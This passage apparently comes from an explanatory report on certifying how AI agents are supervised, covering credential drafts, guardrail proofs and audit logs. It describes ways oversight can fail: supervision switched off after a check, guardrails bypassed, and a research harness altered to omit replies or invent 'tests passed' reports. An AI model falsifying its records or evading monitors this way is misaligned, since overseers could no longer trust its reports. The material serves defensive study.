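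A new certificate may also rest on an old check. When the Forum voted, a CA could reuse proof that someone controlled a domain for 398 days, so a certificate could rely on a check made up to 796 days earlier. From March 2029 the reuse limit will be 10 days, and the maximum will fall to 57. This matters even more for oversight attestations. If an issuer signed a new one every week without checking the supervision again, each would have a recent date but rest on the same old evidence. An operator who knew when the issuer would check could also switch the supervision off straight afterwards, and the attestation would then be false for nearly its full lifetime.

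### The price of short lives

By late 2026 many certificates expired much sooner than the rules required. Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) announced that the default lifetime would fall from 90 days to 64 on 10 February 2027 and to 45 in 2028. By then Let's Encrypt will reuse a domain check for only seven hours. Its shortest-lived certificates last 160 hours, according to *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*. Subscribers have to ask for these, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default, because many sites have not fully automated their renewals.

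The main drawback of shorter certificate lives is that sites have to automate renewal. A site that renews after two-thirds of a certificate's life needs a new 398-day certificate about every nine months, a 47-day one about once a month and a six-day one more than 80 times a year, which is too often to do by hand. After its 2020 incident, Let's Encrypt promised to develop a way to warn subscribers' systems automatically before a revocation. Renewal software can now get the renewal time from the CA through an extension called ACME Renewal Information. DigiCert did not yet support it in 2024 and said this had contributed to the delay.

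Shorter lives also leave less time to fix a failed renewal. *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* (Ristić, 2026) calculates that a site which renews 47-day certificates after 30 days has about two weeks to make the repair. A site which renews seven-day certificates after four days has only three days, and perhaps one if the failure happens at a weekend. Apple has said it will cap the new post-quantum certificates at seven days. Chrome's draft policy allows up to 47 days, but Chrome expects the main CA signature to cover only seven.

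Browser makers worried about hard failure because a CA's breakdown would also have taken down its customers' sites. Short-lived certificates bring back part of that risk. A brief outage does no harm, but if a CA could not issue certificates for a week, every site that relied on its six-day certificates would stop working unless it could switch to another CA.

Short-lived certificates also change what an issuer has to do when it no longer wants to vouch for someone. The Forum's rules, as reproduced in *Reasons for Revoking a Subscriber Certificate*, exempt them from mandatory revocation, so the CA can decline to renew them instead. In 2024, Alegeus won a delay of up to seven days, which is longer than a six-day certificate lasts. With certificates that short, Alegeus would have had to ask the court to make DigiCert sign new ones.

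## 2025 and 2026: proposals to certify how an agent is supervised

Several of the credentials engineers have proposed for AI agents since 2025 would expire within a day, so revoking them would matter less than it did for year-long web certificates. There is less agreement on what these credentials should certify. A company receiving a request from an unfamiliar agent may want to know which agent it is and who runs it (identity), what it may do and who gave it permission (authority), and whether anyone supervises it.

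An agent's identity, its authority and its supervision are separate facts. The storage company might have proof that a request comes from a particular agent at a particular law firm, and that a partner in the firm has allowed it to send email until six o'clock. Both could be true while the partner is asleep and nobody reads the emails. An agent can also be watched constantly and still lack permission for what it is trying to do. Most of the recent proposals certify identity or authority, and some of their fields are easy to mistake for evidence of supervision.

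### Certificates for agent instances

In January 2025, Chan and colleagues proposed three separate tools: identity binding, agent IDs and certificates. Identity binding would confirm who a person or company is and link them to an agent or its actions, much as a registry links a number plate to a driver. The link need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it if the agent caused harm. An agent ID would distinguish one instance of an agent from another and carry that instance's certificates, which would contain claims about how it works or behaves.

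Their examples of such claims are the tools an agent can use, its capabilities after any modification, its handling of sensitive information, and its permitted level of autonomy. The level of autonomy comes closest to supervision, but it is a limit set in advance. A firm could authorise its agent to act only with a clerk's approval and then let a script give that approval.

The agent's user, the company that deploys it or an outside auditor could make these claims, but Chan and colleagues leave open who should make which. The evidence would also vary. Assessing a modified agent's capabilities would probably require analysing its activity log, and doing that without exposing private information is an unsolved problem. An auditor could examine companies instead, for example by checking that a cloud provider runs only agents that have passed certain safety tests. That would achieve little if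 many people modified agents and ran them themselves.

A counterparty can sometimes test an agent's work instead of relying on a certificate. A software buyer, for example, can run the agent's code without knowing how reliable the agent generally is. But testing the work doesn't reveal whether anyone supervised the agent, because an email that somebody approved looks the same as one that nobody read.

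Chan and colleagues hope that certificates will start a race to the top, in which developers adopt good practices because others prefer to deal with certified agents. They warn that some properties may be impossible to verify, such as whether an agent will ever break a safety rule, and that others may be too intrusive to check, such as whether it has ever dealt with a particular other agent. Certifiers may also be incompetent or captured by the businesses they certify, and TRUSTe is the paper's main example. They suggest overseeing certifiers and requiring them to disclose how they work. The web has versions of both in its root programs and public logs.

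The paper is a research agenda and sets no lifetime for a certificate. Its open questions include the conditions for withdrawing one. It also notes that a claim about an agent's future behaviour may become outdated as the agent continues to run.

### Autonomy certificates

In June 2025, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang) described one kind of certificate in more detail. The paper defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and it distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user. In its running example, a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

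| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two divide the tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only for obstacles, passwords or consequential actions |
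| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its log or switch it off |

In their view, developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while a program that can only do arithmetic has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without anyone checking it.

An autonomy certificate would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, instructions and tools in a given setting. To get one, the developer submits a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", modeled on a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular context. The autonomy case presents arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher, and states the conditions under which this holds. The issuer runs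 its own private tests, then either signs the certificate or asks for a revised agent or case.

Feng and colleagues also sketch a way to measure an agent's level.

1. The evaluator chooses a set of tasks and a pass mark, T.
2. In the first round, the agent works alone. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it counts as level 5.
3. If it falls short, a user joins in, but only to do what an approver would, such as accepting or refusing proposed actions. An agent that now reaches T counts as level 4.
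4. If it still falls short, the user also gives advice, as at level 3. Further rounds add shared work and then direct control.
5. The user keeps a record of their involvement throughout. The evaluator assigns the level from the record of the round in which the agent passed.

Placing an agent at level 1 takes five rounds, so an evaluator can save money by starting at the level they expect and then giving more or less help.

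The method has a weakness, because it measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which depends on ability as well as design. Suppose T is 80%, and an agent completes 60% of its tasks alone, 72% with approvals and 85% with advice. It counts as level 3. But it may have fallen short in the first round because it made too many mistakes, without ever stopping to ask for permission. An incompetent agent that acts without asking could therefore receive a certificate for cautious behaviour. If a better model later raised its unaided score to 82%, the same test would put it at level 5, although nobody had changed when it asks for permission. Feng and colleagues present the method as an early idea. An issuer could fix much of the problem by also recording what the agent does when it needs an answer and gets none.

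The suggested issuers are companies, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and non-profits such as METR, which evaluates AI models. Feng and colleagues compare the companies' role to Cloudflare's in providing certificates for websites. Issuing an autonomy certificate is harder than this comparison suggests, because it requires several rounds of testing and a judgement about the results, whereas a CA's software can check control of a domain in seconds.

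A certificate has no fixed term, but it becomes invalid when the agent's specifications or setting change, for example if the agent gains a tool that can alter a database or moves from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer must then repeat the procedure, though a small change might need only a quick review. Feng and colleagues don't describe how an issuer would withdraw a certificate or learn of a change that the developer hadn't reported.

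Above all, the certificate limits the autonomy designed into an agent but does not show that anyone is watching it. One firm might have a clerk read each request from a level 4 agent, while another connects the same agent to a program that accepts everything. Both could show the same certificate. The second firm might still be complying with the certificate's terms, because Feng and colleagues count other AI agents as users. Conversely, a level 5 agent may have an attentive observer ready to switch it off.

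### ACAP, a credential for one task

Other proposals come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. Most drafts never become standards.

In *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, Yakung (2026) proposed a signed credential for each task that a person gives an agent. The draft is dated 26 March 2026, with an expiry date of 27 September. A service called the issuer signs the credentials, which contain the following main fields.

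| Field | Content | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The agent's name | Identity |
| Program checksum (optional) | A fingerprint of the agent's software | Identity |
| User | An identifier for the person who started the task | Identity |
| Instruction hash | A fingerprint of that person's original instruction | Authority |
| Scope | Permitted actions, such as reading or drafting email | Authority |
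| Chain and depth | The numbers of the credentials from which this one descends, and how many steps down it is | Authority |
| Expiry time | One hour after issue by default and 24 hours at most | Authority |
| Approval (optional) | The request's number, the approver's identity and the service that checked it | Authority, with some evidence of supervision |

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Summarise today's messages and draft replies." The issuer computes the SHA-256 hash of those exact words and puts it in the credential. Anyone who has the original text can recompute the hash and confirm that the credential derives from that instruction.

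The hash only shows what Alice asked for, so if a malicious email tricks the agent into forwarding her messages to a stranger, the agent's credential still carries the correct hash. Yakung acknowledges this and expects the hash to help investigators detect misuse afterwards. The hash is also weak evidence that Alice gave the instruction. The issuer must refuse a request that lacks a user identifier or an instruction, but the fields that would record Alice's login are optional.

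An agent can pass part of its task to another agent, up to ten steps down. The issuer then signs a new credential that can't outlast the old one or exceed its permissions. For example, Alice's agent, which may read and draft email, can let a second agent read email but not send it.

This is a sensible limit, but the service that receives the second agent's credential cannot check that it was followed. The credential lists the numbers of its ancestors, not their permissions, so the service has to trust that the issuer compared them. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that often only the issuer's policy prevents a later agent from having more authority than an earlier one.

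### Approval and withdrawal in ACAP

Some tasks need a person's explicit approval before an agent may pass them on. The procedure has four stages.

1. The agent asks the issuer for a new credential, listing the permissions it wants and describing the purpose.
2. The issuer records the request as pending, and the agent checks back for the answer. A request that nobody answers in time counts as refused.
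3. A person reviews the request. To approve it, they log in through an identity provider, such as their company's sign-in service, and the issuer verifies the login.
4. The issuer confirms that the original credential is still valid and signs the new one, with the approver's identity in it.

The login makes this approval better evidence than a click in the agent's own window, but it doesn't show that a person approves every external email. Alice approves a set of permissions rather than each message, so once she lets the agent send email, it could send one message or several hundred before the credential expires. The agent also supplies the description she reads. The credential includes her name but not that description, so a service can't use it to check what she thought she was approving. In Ganesan's design, by contrast, the approver's device signs a fingerprint of a single action.

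Later credentials also inherit the approval fields. If Alice's agent passes its permission to a second agent, which passes it to a third, the third agent's credential names Alice as the approver, though she may never have heard of that agent. Her name stays there until a new approval further down the chain replaces it, and it proves only that the issuer recorded her approval of an earlier step.

When the issuer revokes a credential, it also revokes every credential that descends from that one, so Alice could stop a whole team of agents by having the first credential revoked. Services must consult the issuer's revocation records every time they check a credential. The draft does not specify what a service should do if it can't reach those records. In the same situation, browsers mostly accepted the certificate.

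Without such a check, revoking a credential does not end its descendants, because the expiry times already written into them stay the same. Yakung argues that revocation does effectively end them, since they can't outlast the credential. But if the issuer revokes a 24-hour credential after one hour, a service that does not consult the records could accept a descendant for another 23 hours.

ACAP also logs events, including approvals. Each log entry contains a hash of the previous entry's hash, the type of event, the credential's number and the time. The hash leaves out the permissions and the approver's name, so somebody with access to the database could replace Alice's name with Bob's and the log would still pass its integrity check. The hash should cover the whole entry. Yakung does recommend copying the log to storage that nobody can overwrite or to a public log, and comparing the log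 with the copy would expose the change.

### AIMS, and why a click is not authorisation

A draft with more support, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), describes how to use existing standards for agents instead of inventing a new credential. It calls its model the Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. Its six authors work for identity, cloud and security companies and for OpenAI. An IETF working group on the identity of running programs has adopted the draft, and a working-group version has replaced the July one, according to the draft's entry in the IETF's records, last updated on 9 September 2026. Adoption means that the group will develop the text, but does not make it a standard.

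In the AIMS draft, an agent is a running program that needs an identifier and a short-lived credential to prove its identity. Before issuing or renewing the credential, the system can check evidence about the agent's software and the environment it runs in. A new web certificate can be issued on the basis of an old check, and repeating the check at each renewal would prevent this for agents. But the draft requires no particular kind of evidence. It accepts the operator's own assertions as well as measurements from secure hardware.

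The agent gets its authority separately, through OAuth, the standard behind the screens where users approve an app's access to their account. The user logs in to an authorisation server and approves the access, and the server gives the agent a token to show to the service. The language model inside the agent must not have access to any of these credentials, because a malicious message could cause it to reveal them.

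Many agents also ask the user to confirm a sensitive step before taking it. Kasselman and colleagues say that this confirmation is not in itself authorisation. A mail service would have only the agent's report that anyone had clicked, and a faulty or hijacked agent could skip the question.

The draft therefore requires the agent to obtain a verifiable grant from the authorisation server. The server can contact the user directly, for instance by phone notification, and the user's answer returns to the server without passing through the agent. The server then issues a token that the service can check. If the law firm's mail service required a fresh token for each external message, the agent could not send one without the server's approval.

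The existing protocol for these notifications doesn't suit approvals in the middle of a task, because the agent has to start the process. *Assembly Required*, by Lombardo, who co-wrote the draft, describes a newer proposal that lets the service start it, the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge. When an agent attempts an operation that needs further permission, the service issues a signed challenge. The agent passes this to another program, which takes it to an authorisation server. The server obtains the approval and issues a token for that transaction only.

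This could be more useful to the storage company than a general certificate of supervision. The company could set its own rule that deleting a file requires approval, and demand proof each time. It would not have to interpret a broad statement about the agent or worry that somebody had switched off the approval step since the last inspection. But the token would not show how carefully the approver had considered the deletion, and the company would need a reason to trust the authorisation server.

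The draft by Kasselman and colleagues treats short lifetimes as an alternative to revocation. Services can also subscribe to security notices, and must stop relying on a token once they learn that it is no longer valid. The draft requires tamper-evident records of the agent, the user, the action, the decision and the time, among other details. The records don't have to include what the user saw before approving an action.

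### EAT-AI, and what hardware can vouch for

An agent's credential can also draw on remote attestation, which uses hardware-signed statements. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026), or EAT-AI, applies an existing format for these statements to AI agents. An earlier draft, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025), concerned agents' capabilities and expired in December 2025.

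In EAT-AI, each layer of a system measures the one above. The hardware measures the protected environment in which the agent runs, and that environment measures the agent's model and settings, so the model's fingerprint comes from the environment rather than from the agent itself. Different owners can sign for their own layers. The token includes a fresh random number to show that it isn't a replay of an old token. If one part fails its check, the verifier must reject the whole token unless its policy allows otherwise.

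The token can identify the model, the agent's owner, the training data and the services that the agent may call. Messous and colleagues describe the token's claims as measurable and verifiable, but some are much easier to measure than others. A machine can compute the fingerprint of the model it has loaded, but it cannot observe which countries the training data came from, how the developer protected privacy during training, or whether the operator will delete a user's data after 24 hours. For those claims, the relying party still depends on whoever supplied the information, even though secure hardware has signed the token. If the model runs on a cloud service that keeps it secret, the token may contain only the model's name, which the verifier compares with the provider's own statement.

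EAT-AI covers an agent's identity and some of its authority, but has no field for human supervision. It includes a fingerprint of the policy on what data the agent may process. A similar field could show that an approval rule was in force. A scheme called proof-of-guardrail uses secure hardware to show that a safety check ran, but neither method could show that a person was reading the requests.

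The February version of the draft was due to expire on 27 August 2026. It sets no lifetime for tokens and no procedure for withdrawing them, and its security considerations section is blank.

### AUDIT, and records of who approved what

Agent identity was a recurring theme at IETF 127, the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports a discussion of whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. Flanagan adds that knowing which software is making a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it.

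Two drafts from that summer deal with agent instances. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) defines signed statements about an instance's identifier, platform, model and environment. *Workload Authorization Grant*, by Carleton of Anthropic (2026), builds on AIMS for companies that host many agents for each customer. The hosting platform runs an issuer for each customer, which signs for that customer's agents. The platform is well placed to know which instances it is running, but it may not know whether anyone at the customer reads the approval requests.

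The work most relevant to supervision was an exploratory IETF session called AUDIT. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) records that the IETF had declined an earlier request for a session in July. The November agenda set aside 90 minutes to discuss the scope, the use cases and a possible charter (the document that defines a working group's task), and allowed no presentations of proposed solutions.

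Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, explain the idea with a flight booking. A user asks their agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket they can't cancel. To get a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents went wrong.

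In this architecture, the user's system records instructions and approvals, the agent records its decisions and actions, and the outside service records what it did. A shared identifier links the records so an auditor can compare them afterwards. At the law firm, an auditor could use them to test the claim that a person approves every external email. The auditor would compare the emails sent, as recorded by the mail service, with the approvals recorded by the user's system. An email with no matching approval would be evidence against the claim.

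Kühlewind and Birkholz want the store of records to be separate from the agent, because an agent's own records cannot settle a dispute with an outsider. But they allow each agent to run its own store, and acknowledge that this requires more trust in its operator. Signed evidence about the records and entry in a public log are optional. The comparison would also fail if the law firm controlled the system that recorded approvals and could add them later. The architecture would help an auditor find out what happened, but it is not meant to stop an email that nobody had approved.

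Detailed records also reduce privacy. Flanagan warns that they could reveal what a person was trying to achieve, such as getting to a job interview without their employer finding out. In ACAP, for example, every agent in a chain receives the same user identifier, task number and instruction hash, so services that compared them could link one person's activities.

None of these designs includes a standard way to certify that somebody is supervising a particular agent. Chan and colleagues' certificates could contain such a claim, but their proposal doesn't specify what evidence would support it.

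| Proposal | Who signs | Claim | Evidence | Lifetime | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent certificate | User, deployer or auditor | An instance's properties, such as its authorised autonomy | Depends on the claim | Not specified | Open question |
| Autonomy certificate | Government body, non-profit or company | The highest level at which an agent may operate | Autonomy case and private tests | Until the agent or its setting changes | No procedure |
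| ACAP credential | The issuing service | Agent, user, instruction, permissions and any approval | The issuer's checks, and a login for approvals | One hour by default, 24 hours at most | Revoking a credential also revokes its descendants |
| AIMS credential and token | Credential issuer and authorisation server | The agent's identity and what it may do | Checks on the software and its surroundings, and the user's permission where needed | Short, with no set length | Expiry and security notices |
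| EAT-AI token | Hardware platform and the owners of each layer | Model, data policy, owner and permitted services | Hardware measurements and owners' declarations | Not specified | No procedure |
| AUDIT records | Each participant or an attestation service, where records are signed | What happened, including approvals | Matching records from the user, agent and service | Kept for later audit | Does not apply to records of past events |

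## Tests in 2026 of what the evidence can prove

An issuer that certified an agent's supervision could rely on signed logs, measurements by secure hardware, or records that somebody else keeps. In 2026 researchers examined how much each can prove. Their experiments involved automated filters and coding agents rather than a person approving emails, but most of the limits they found would also apply to a person's approval.

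### Proof that a filter ran

Some developers run an agent with a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's messages and actions and blocks those that break its rules. A guardrail is an automated form of supervision, but someone using the agent over the internet can't see whether the developer runs one. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) designed a way to prove that the guardrail ran. The guardrail's code has to be public, but the rest of the agent, which may contain trade secrets, can stay private.

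1. The developer starts a wrapper program, with the guardrail inside it, in an enclave, a part of a cloud server that is isolated from the rest of the machine. The server computes a hash of this program, the measurement m.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the enclave. The measurement does not cover it, so it can stay secret.
3. The user sends an instruction, x. The wrapper passes the agent's work through the guardrail and produces a response, r.
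4. The wrapper computes a commitment, d = Hash(x, r), which ties the response to the instruction.
5. The server signs a document containing m and d with a key that the developer cannot reach.
6. The user checks that the signature leads back to the server company's published certificate, that m matches the hash of the public code, and that d matches the hash of the instruction and response.

A developer who weakens the guardrail changes m, and one who rewrites the response afterwards changes d. Jin and colleagues tested both attacks, altering the guardrail's code 10 times and the response 100 times. They also altered a random byte of the signed document 100 times. The user's checks detected every change. The tests confirm that the software works as designed, though they covered attacks the designers had in mind.

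Their demonstration, a Telegram chatbot, used a weaker commitment that left out x. A user could still confirm that the guardrail had passed the answer, but not which question the answer belonged to. A dishonest developer could therefore reuse the answer "Yes, that is safe", with its genuine proof, for a different question.

Jin and colleagues found that running the guardrail this way made the agent 34% slower on average, with individual operations taking 25% to 38% longer. On one set of test messages, an answer took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Signing added about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, or about $138 a month. That is 18.5 times as much as an ordinary server that could run the same agent, which would cost about $7.50 a month. A business could easily afford this for an agent that handles legal files.

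The more serious problem is that the proof identifies exactly which guardrail ran but doesn't measure how good it is. The content filter in the experiment, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of the unsafe items in a public collection of chat messages. The other 46% would pass with a valid proof that the filter had run. The relevant figure for the recipient is that 13% of the items the filter judged safe were unsafe, though this share depends on how many unsafe items there were to begin with. A second guardrail, which checked facts, caught 81% of false statements.

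Publishing the code also lets a dishonest developer search for harmful content that the guardrail misses. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the proof as proof of safety and recommend that users demand it only for guardrails that experts regard as best practice. Somebody would then have to decide which guardrails qualify, much as browser makers decide which CAs to trust.

### What secure hardware vouches for

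The experiment ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the signature relied on an ordinary chain of certificates. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* explains that the chain ends at a root certificate, valid for 30 years, created with Amazon's own private certificate authority. Anyone verifying a proof must check the certificates' dates but turn off the revocation list check.

The user of a hardware proof, like a browser maker, needs a reason to trust the root. On the web, a browser maker can remove a CA that misbehaves. Here Amazon runs the server, measures the program and signs the result, and there is no root program that could remove Amazon. Jin and colleagues argue that relying on Amazon avoids adding another party, because the developer already depends on the cloud company. That is a good argument for the developer, but the user may never have chosen Amazon.

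The attestation also covers only what happens inside the enclave. In the experiment, both the agent's language model and Llama Guard ran on outside services. Users could tell from the measured program which service it would contact and how, but they had to decide whether to trust the service's answer. The private agent posed another risk because it ran inside the enclave without being measured. If the wrapper let it execute arbitrary commands, the agent could bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only written instructions for the model, with no executable code.

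*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to one chipmaker's secure hardware, describes a measurement as "identity, not behavior". If the approved program has a hidden flaw, the hardware will still correctly certify it. Researchers have also defeated the hardware protections behind such proofs in several current processors. Asad and colleagues point out that the design trusts whoever physically holds the machine.

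A user therefore needs to know who that is, and standard remote attestation can't prove it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation managing a machine sign a certificate for its processor's unique number. The verifier would compare that number with the one in the hardware's own evidence. Sakurai's prototype added only about five milliseconds to the check. But the certificate is itself an attestation that needs another root and another revocation list, and the user has to trust the organisation to guard its machines.

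Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes replacing trust in a machine with mathematical proof. An agent would attach to an action a proof that the action meets a formally written policy, and the recipient could check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating the computation. For the law firm's emails, the policy might require an approver's signature on the recipient's address and the attachment. The proof would then show that such a signature existed, but not that a person had made it. Gabbay adds that such a proof doesn't show that the policy is the right one.

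### What would settle the email claim

To establish whether a person approved the emails, an auditor needs records of what happened. Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable only if its policy, scope, required records and rule for reaching a verdict are fixed before anyone judges it, and the auditor can obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it doesn't specify a policy, scope, records or rule.

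For claims that every action followed a policy, the rule allows three verdicts.

- **Contradicted:** The records establish that at least one action broke the policy. If the breach consists of something missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** The evidence shows that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and every one of those actions complied.
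- **Undecidable:** The records establish neither. The auditor names the record that is missing.

Zhao and colleagues apply these verdicts to a firm whose agent summarises the documents in one legal matter and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". They rewrite this as a claim that every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a permission from the firm's authorisation server that names the recipient and contains the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the permission before the agent sends the email.

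The new claim is narrower than the firm's original because it excludes emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. A customer who had read only the original claim might not expect either exception.

Three logs are relevant to the claim. The agent writes one, the authorisation server records permissions in another, and the mail gateway records deliveries in the third. Every external email is supposed to pass through the gateway. The auditor's findings depend on which logs are available.

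| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings, which include an approval step and allow email to any address | The claim is undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
| B | Matching entries in all three logs for one email, with the approval four seconds before delivery | This email complied, but the claim still depends on all the others |
| C | An email to a press address, confirmed in the agent's chat window and delivered by the gateway, with no permission in a complete server log | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
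| D | An email for which the agent's log names no permission, while the server's log for that hour has been lost | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A signed agent log that passes verification and lists three emails, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In state C, somebody may have clicked "confirm", but the agent's own software recorded the click. P-7 requires a permission from the server, as does the AIMS draft for such confirmations. The verdict concerns only whether the policy was met, and the user may well have wanted the email to be sent.

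State D differs from state C mainly in that the server's log has disappeared. A firm that loses its records can therefore get a milder verdict than one that keeps them. Zhao and colleagues want auditors to report the lost log as a separate fault. An issuer could go further and refuse to certify supervision whenever the verdict is undecidable, which would remove any advantage in losing records.

In state E, the agent might have sent the fourth email by a route its log didn't cover. The log might also have dropped the entry, or a person might have used the agent's account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could have told these explanations apart.

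Zhao and colleagues constructed the case for teaching. No agent ran, the records are invented, and they say the case "measures nothing". They also haven't tested the method on real auditors or real logs. They suggest testing it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors still reach the right verdict.

### Two histories that leave the same log

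Zhao and colleagues prove that some of the undecidable verdicts in the example are unavoidable. They assume that the agent and the team that runs it write their own records and may leave actions out, but never record an action that didn't happen. They also assume that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the agent's team cannot alter those records.

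Here, a world is one possible history of the period together with the records it leaves. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never returns "supported" when the claim is false or "contradicted" when the claim is true.

The same-records lemma states that a sound rule must return "undecidable" in two worlds if it is given identical records in both but the claim is true in only one.

1. The rule reads the same records in both worlds, so it returns the same verdict in both.
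2. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false.
3. "Contradicted" would be wrong in the world where the claim is true, so only "undecidable" is left.

Suppose the agent sends emails a and b in one case, both with permission. In another case, it also sends c without permission and leaves c out of its log. The log lists only a and b in both cases, so an auditor cannot tell from the log which one happened.

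Three conditions for supporting a claim follow from the lemma.

The first is coverage. If the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing any independent record, a sound rule can never return "supported". The auditor needs evidence that rules out such an action, such as the log of a gateway that every email must pass through. Comparing the gateway's log with the agent's in both directions would also expose emails that the agent logged but the gateway never delivered.

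The second condition is that each approval must be tied to the details of the action. Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each recipient and attachment, but the independent record shows only that somebody approved "sending email". An approved message to a lawyer and an unapproved one to a newspaper can then leave the same record. ACAP's credentials have this weakness.

The third condition separates completeness from integrity. A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if it contains every event it should. Signatures and hash chains protect integrity. But if the agent never records email c, the remaining entries are still genuine, the chain is unbroken and every signature verifies. An outside party that stored fingerprints of the log would detect later edits but not this omission, because it would have no fingerprint of the missing entry.

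Other designers of logging systems accept this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes tamper-evident records of agents' actions, acknowledges that its recorder misses any action that bypasses the monitored gateway. *HANSARD* (2026), another design, partly addresses this by numbering the entries on each monitored channel. If a gateway numbers its emails and the supplied record goes from 17 to 19, the auditor knows that one is missing. An email sent through a personal account would get no number, so the auditor could not tell from the numbering that it was missing.

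The lemma also shows why supervision is hard to certify. One unapproved email can contradict the claim that "a person approves every external email", so an issuer that signs it needs evidence about every such email. On these assumptions, the issuer can't justify signing from the operator's own records, however well the operator has protected them.

Some of the assumptions are generous, since real gateways have faults and someone other than the account's holder may give an approval. Zhao and colleagues therefore present the conditions as necessary but not sufficient. If agents could also invent actions, the lemma would still hold, but the agent's own entry for an email could no longer be used to establish a contradiction.

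A complete and accurate log may still not show whether a person was able to intervene, a question Janssen (2026) considers in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*. Recording when an action ran and that the agent had permission is not enough. The log must also show that somebody had the authority to stop the action and enough time to do so. An attestation that an agent has an off switch would need the same information. Janssen has published a plan to test this with panels of experts, but no results.

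### Twenty-eight false records

It is easy to make a real agent's record omit or invent events. The program around an agent's language model, called a harness, carries out the model's requests to use tools and usually writes the record of the run. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified the harness of the coding agent aider so that it wrote false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a report, which the model had never written, that the agent had rerun all the tests and they had passed.

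The harness also kept a hash chain over its record, which verified in all 28 runs because the harness had computed it over the false text. A log kept outside the harness exposed all 28 falsehoods. The paper takes its title from the courts' distrust of what people say about their own conduct.

Dai and colleagues call their outside log a ledger. It records everything that passes between the harness and the model, as well as the programs the agent starts and the files it changes. A harness needs both kinds of activity to get anything done. Software then compares the ledger with the harness's own record to find items the harness left out, which appear only in the ledger, and items it invented or altered, which appear only in the record.

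The 28 runs were the easiest test, because the researchers knew in advance what was false. A harder test used 84 runs with a different company's model, and the researchers fixed the comparison rules before any records existed. They altered 66 of the records in one place each, and the ledger exposed 64 of the alterations. It raised no false alarms on the 84 originals, though with a sample of that size the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.5%.

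An earlier test shows why it mattered to set the rules before reading the records. In that test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. After the researchers read the records and added exceptions for harmless differences, it flagged only one unaltered record.

Readers without a ledger did much worse. Dai and colleagues gave altered and unaltered records to three AI models and to human volunteers, and asked whether anyone had changed them. The last row gives the ledger's results on different records, those from the 84 runs.

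| Who or what checked | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with the ledger | 97% | 0% |

Gemini found most of the alterations, but only by also suspecting two in five honest records. The researchers made the alterations with some care, so clumsier ones would be easier to spot. A stronger model might do better, but it would still be reading a single account with nothing to compare it with. The models were often right about other things. In 91% of runs, Claude correctly named the fault that the agent had been asked to fix. A reader can therefore understand a record well and still not notice that part of it is false.

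Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. Another harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool request at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Nobody had modified SWE-agent in the later test, but 19 of its 28 records had gaps because it had rejected replies for this reason or because a request was invalid. Of 365 unaltered records that the researchers compared with the ledger, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. These records looked orderly, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had the ledger to compare them with.

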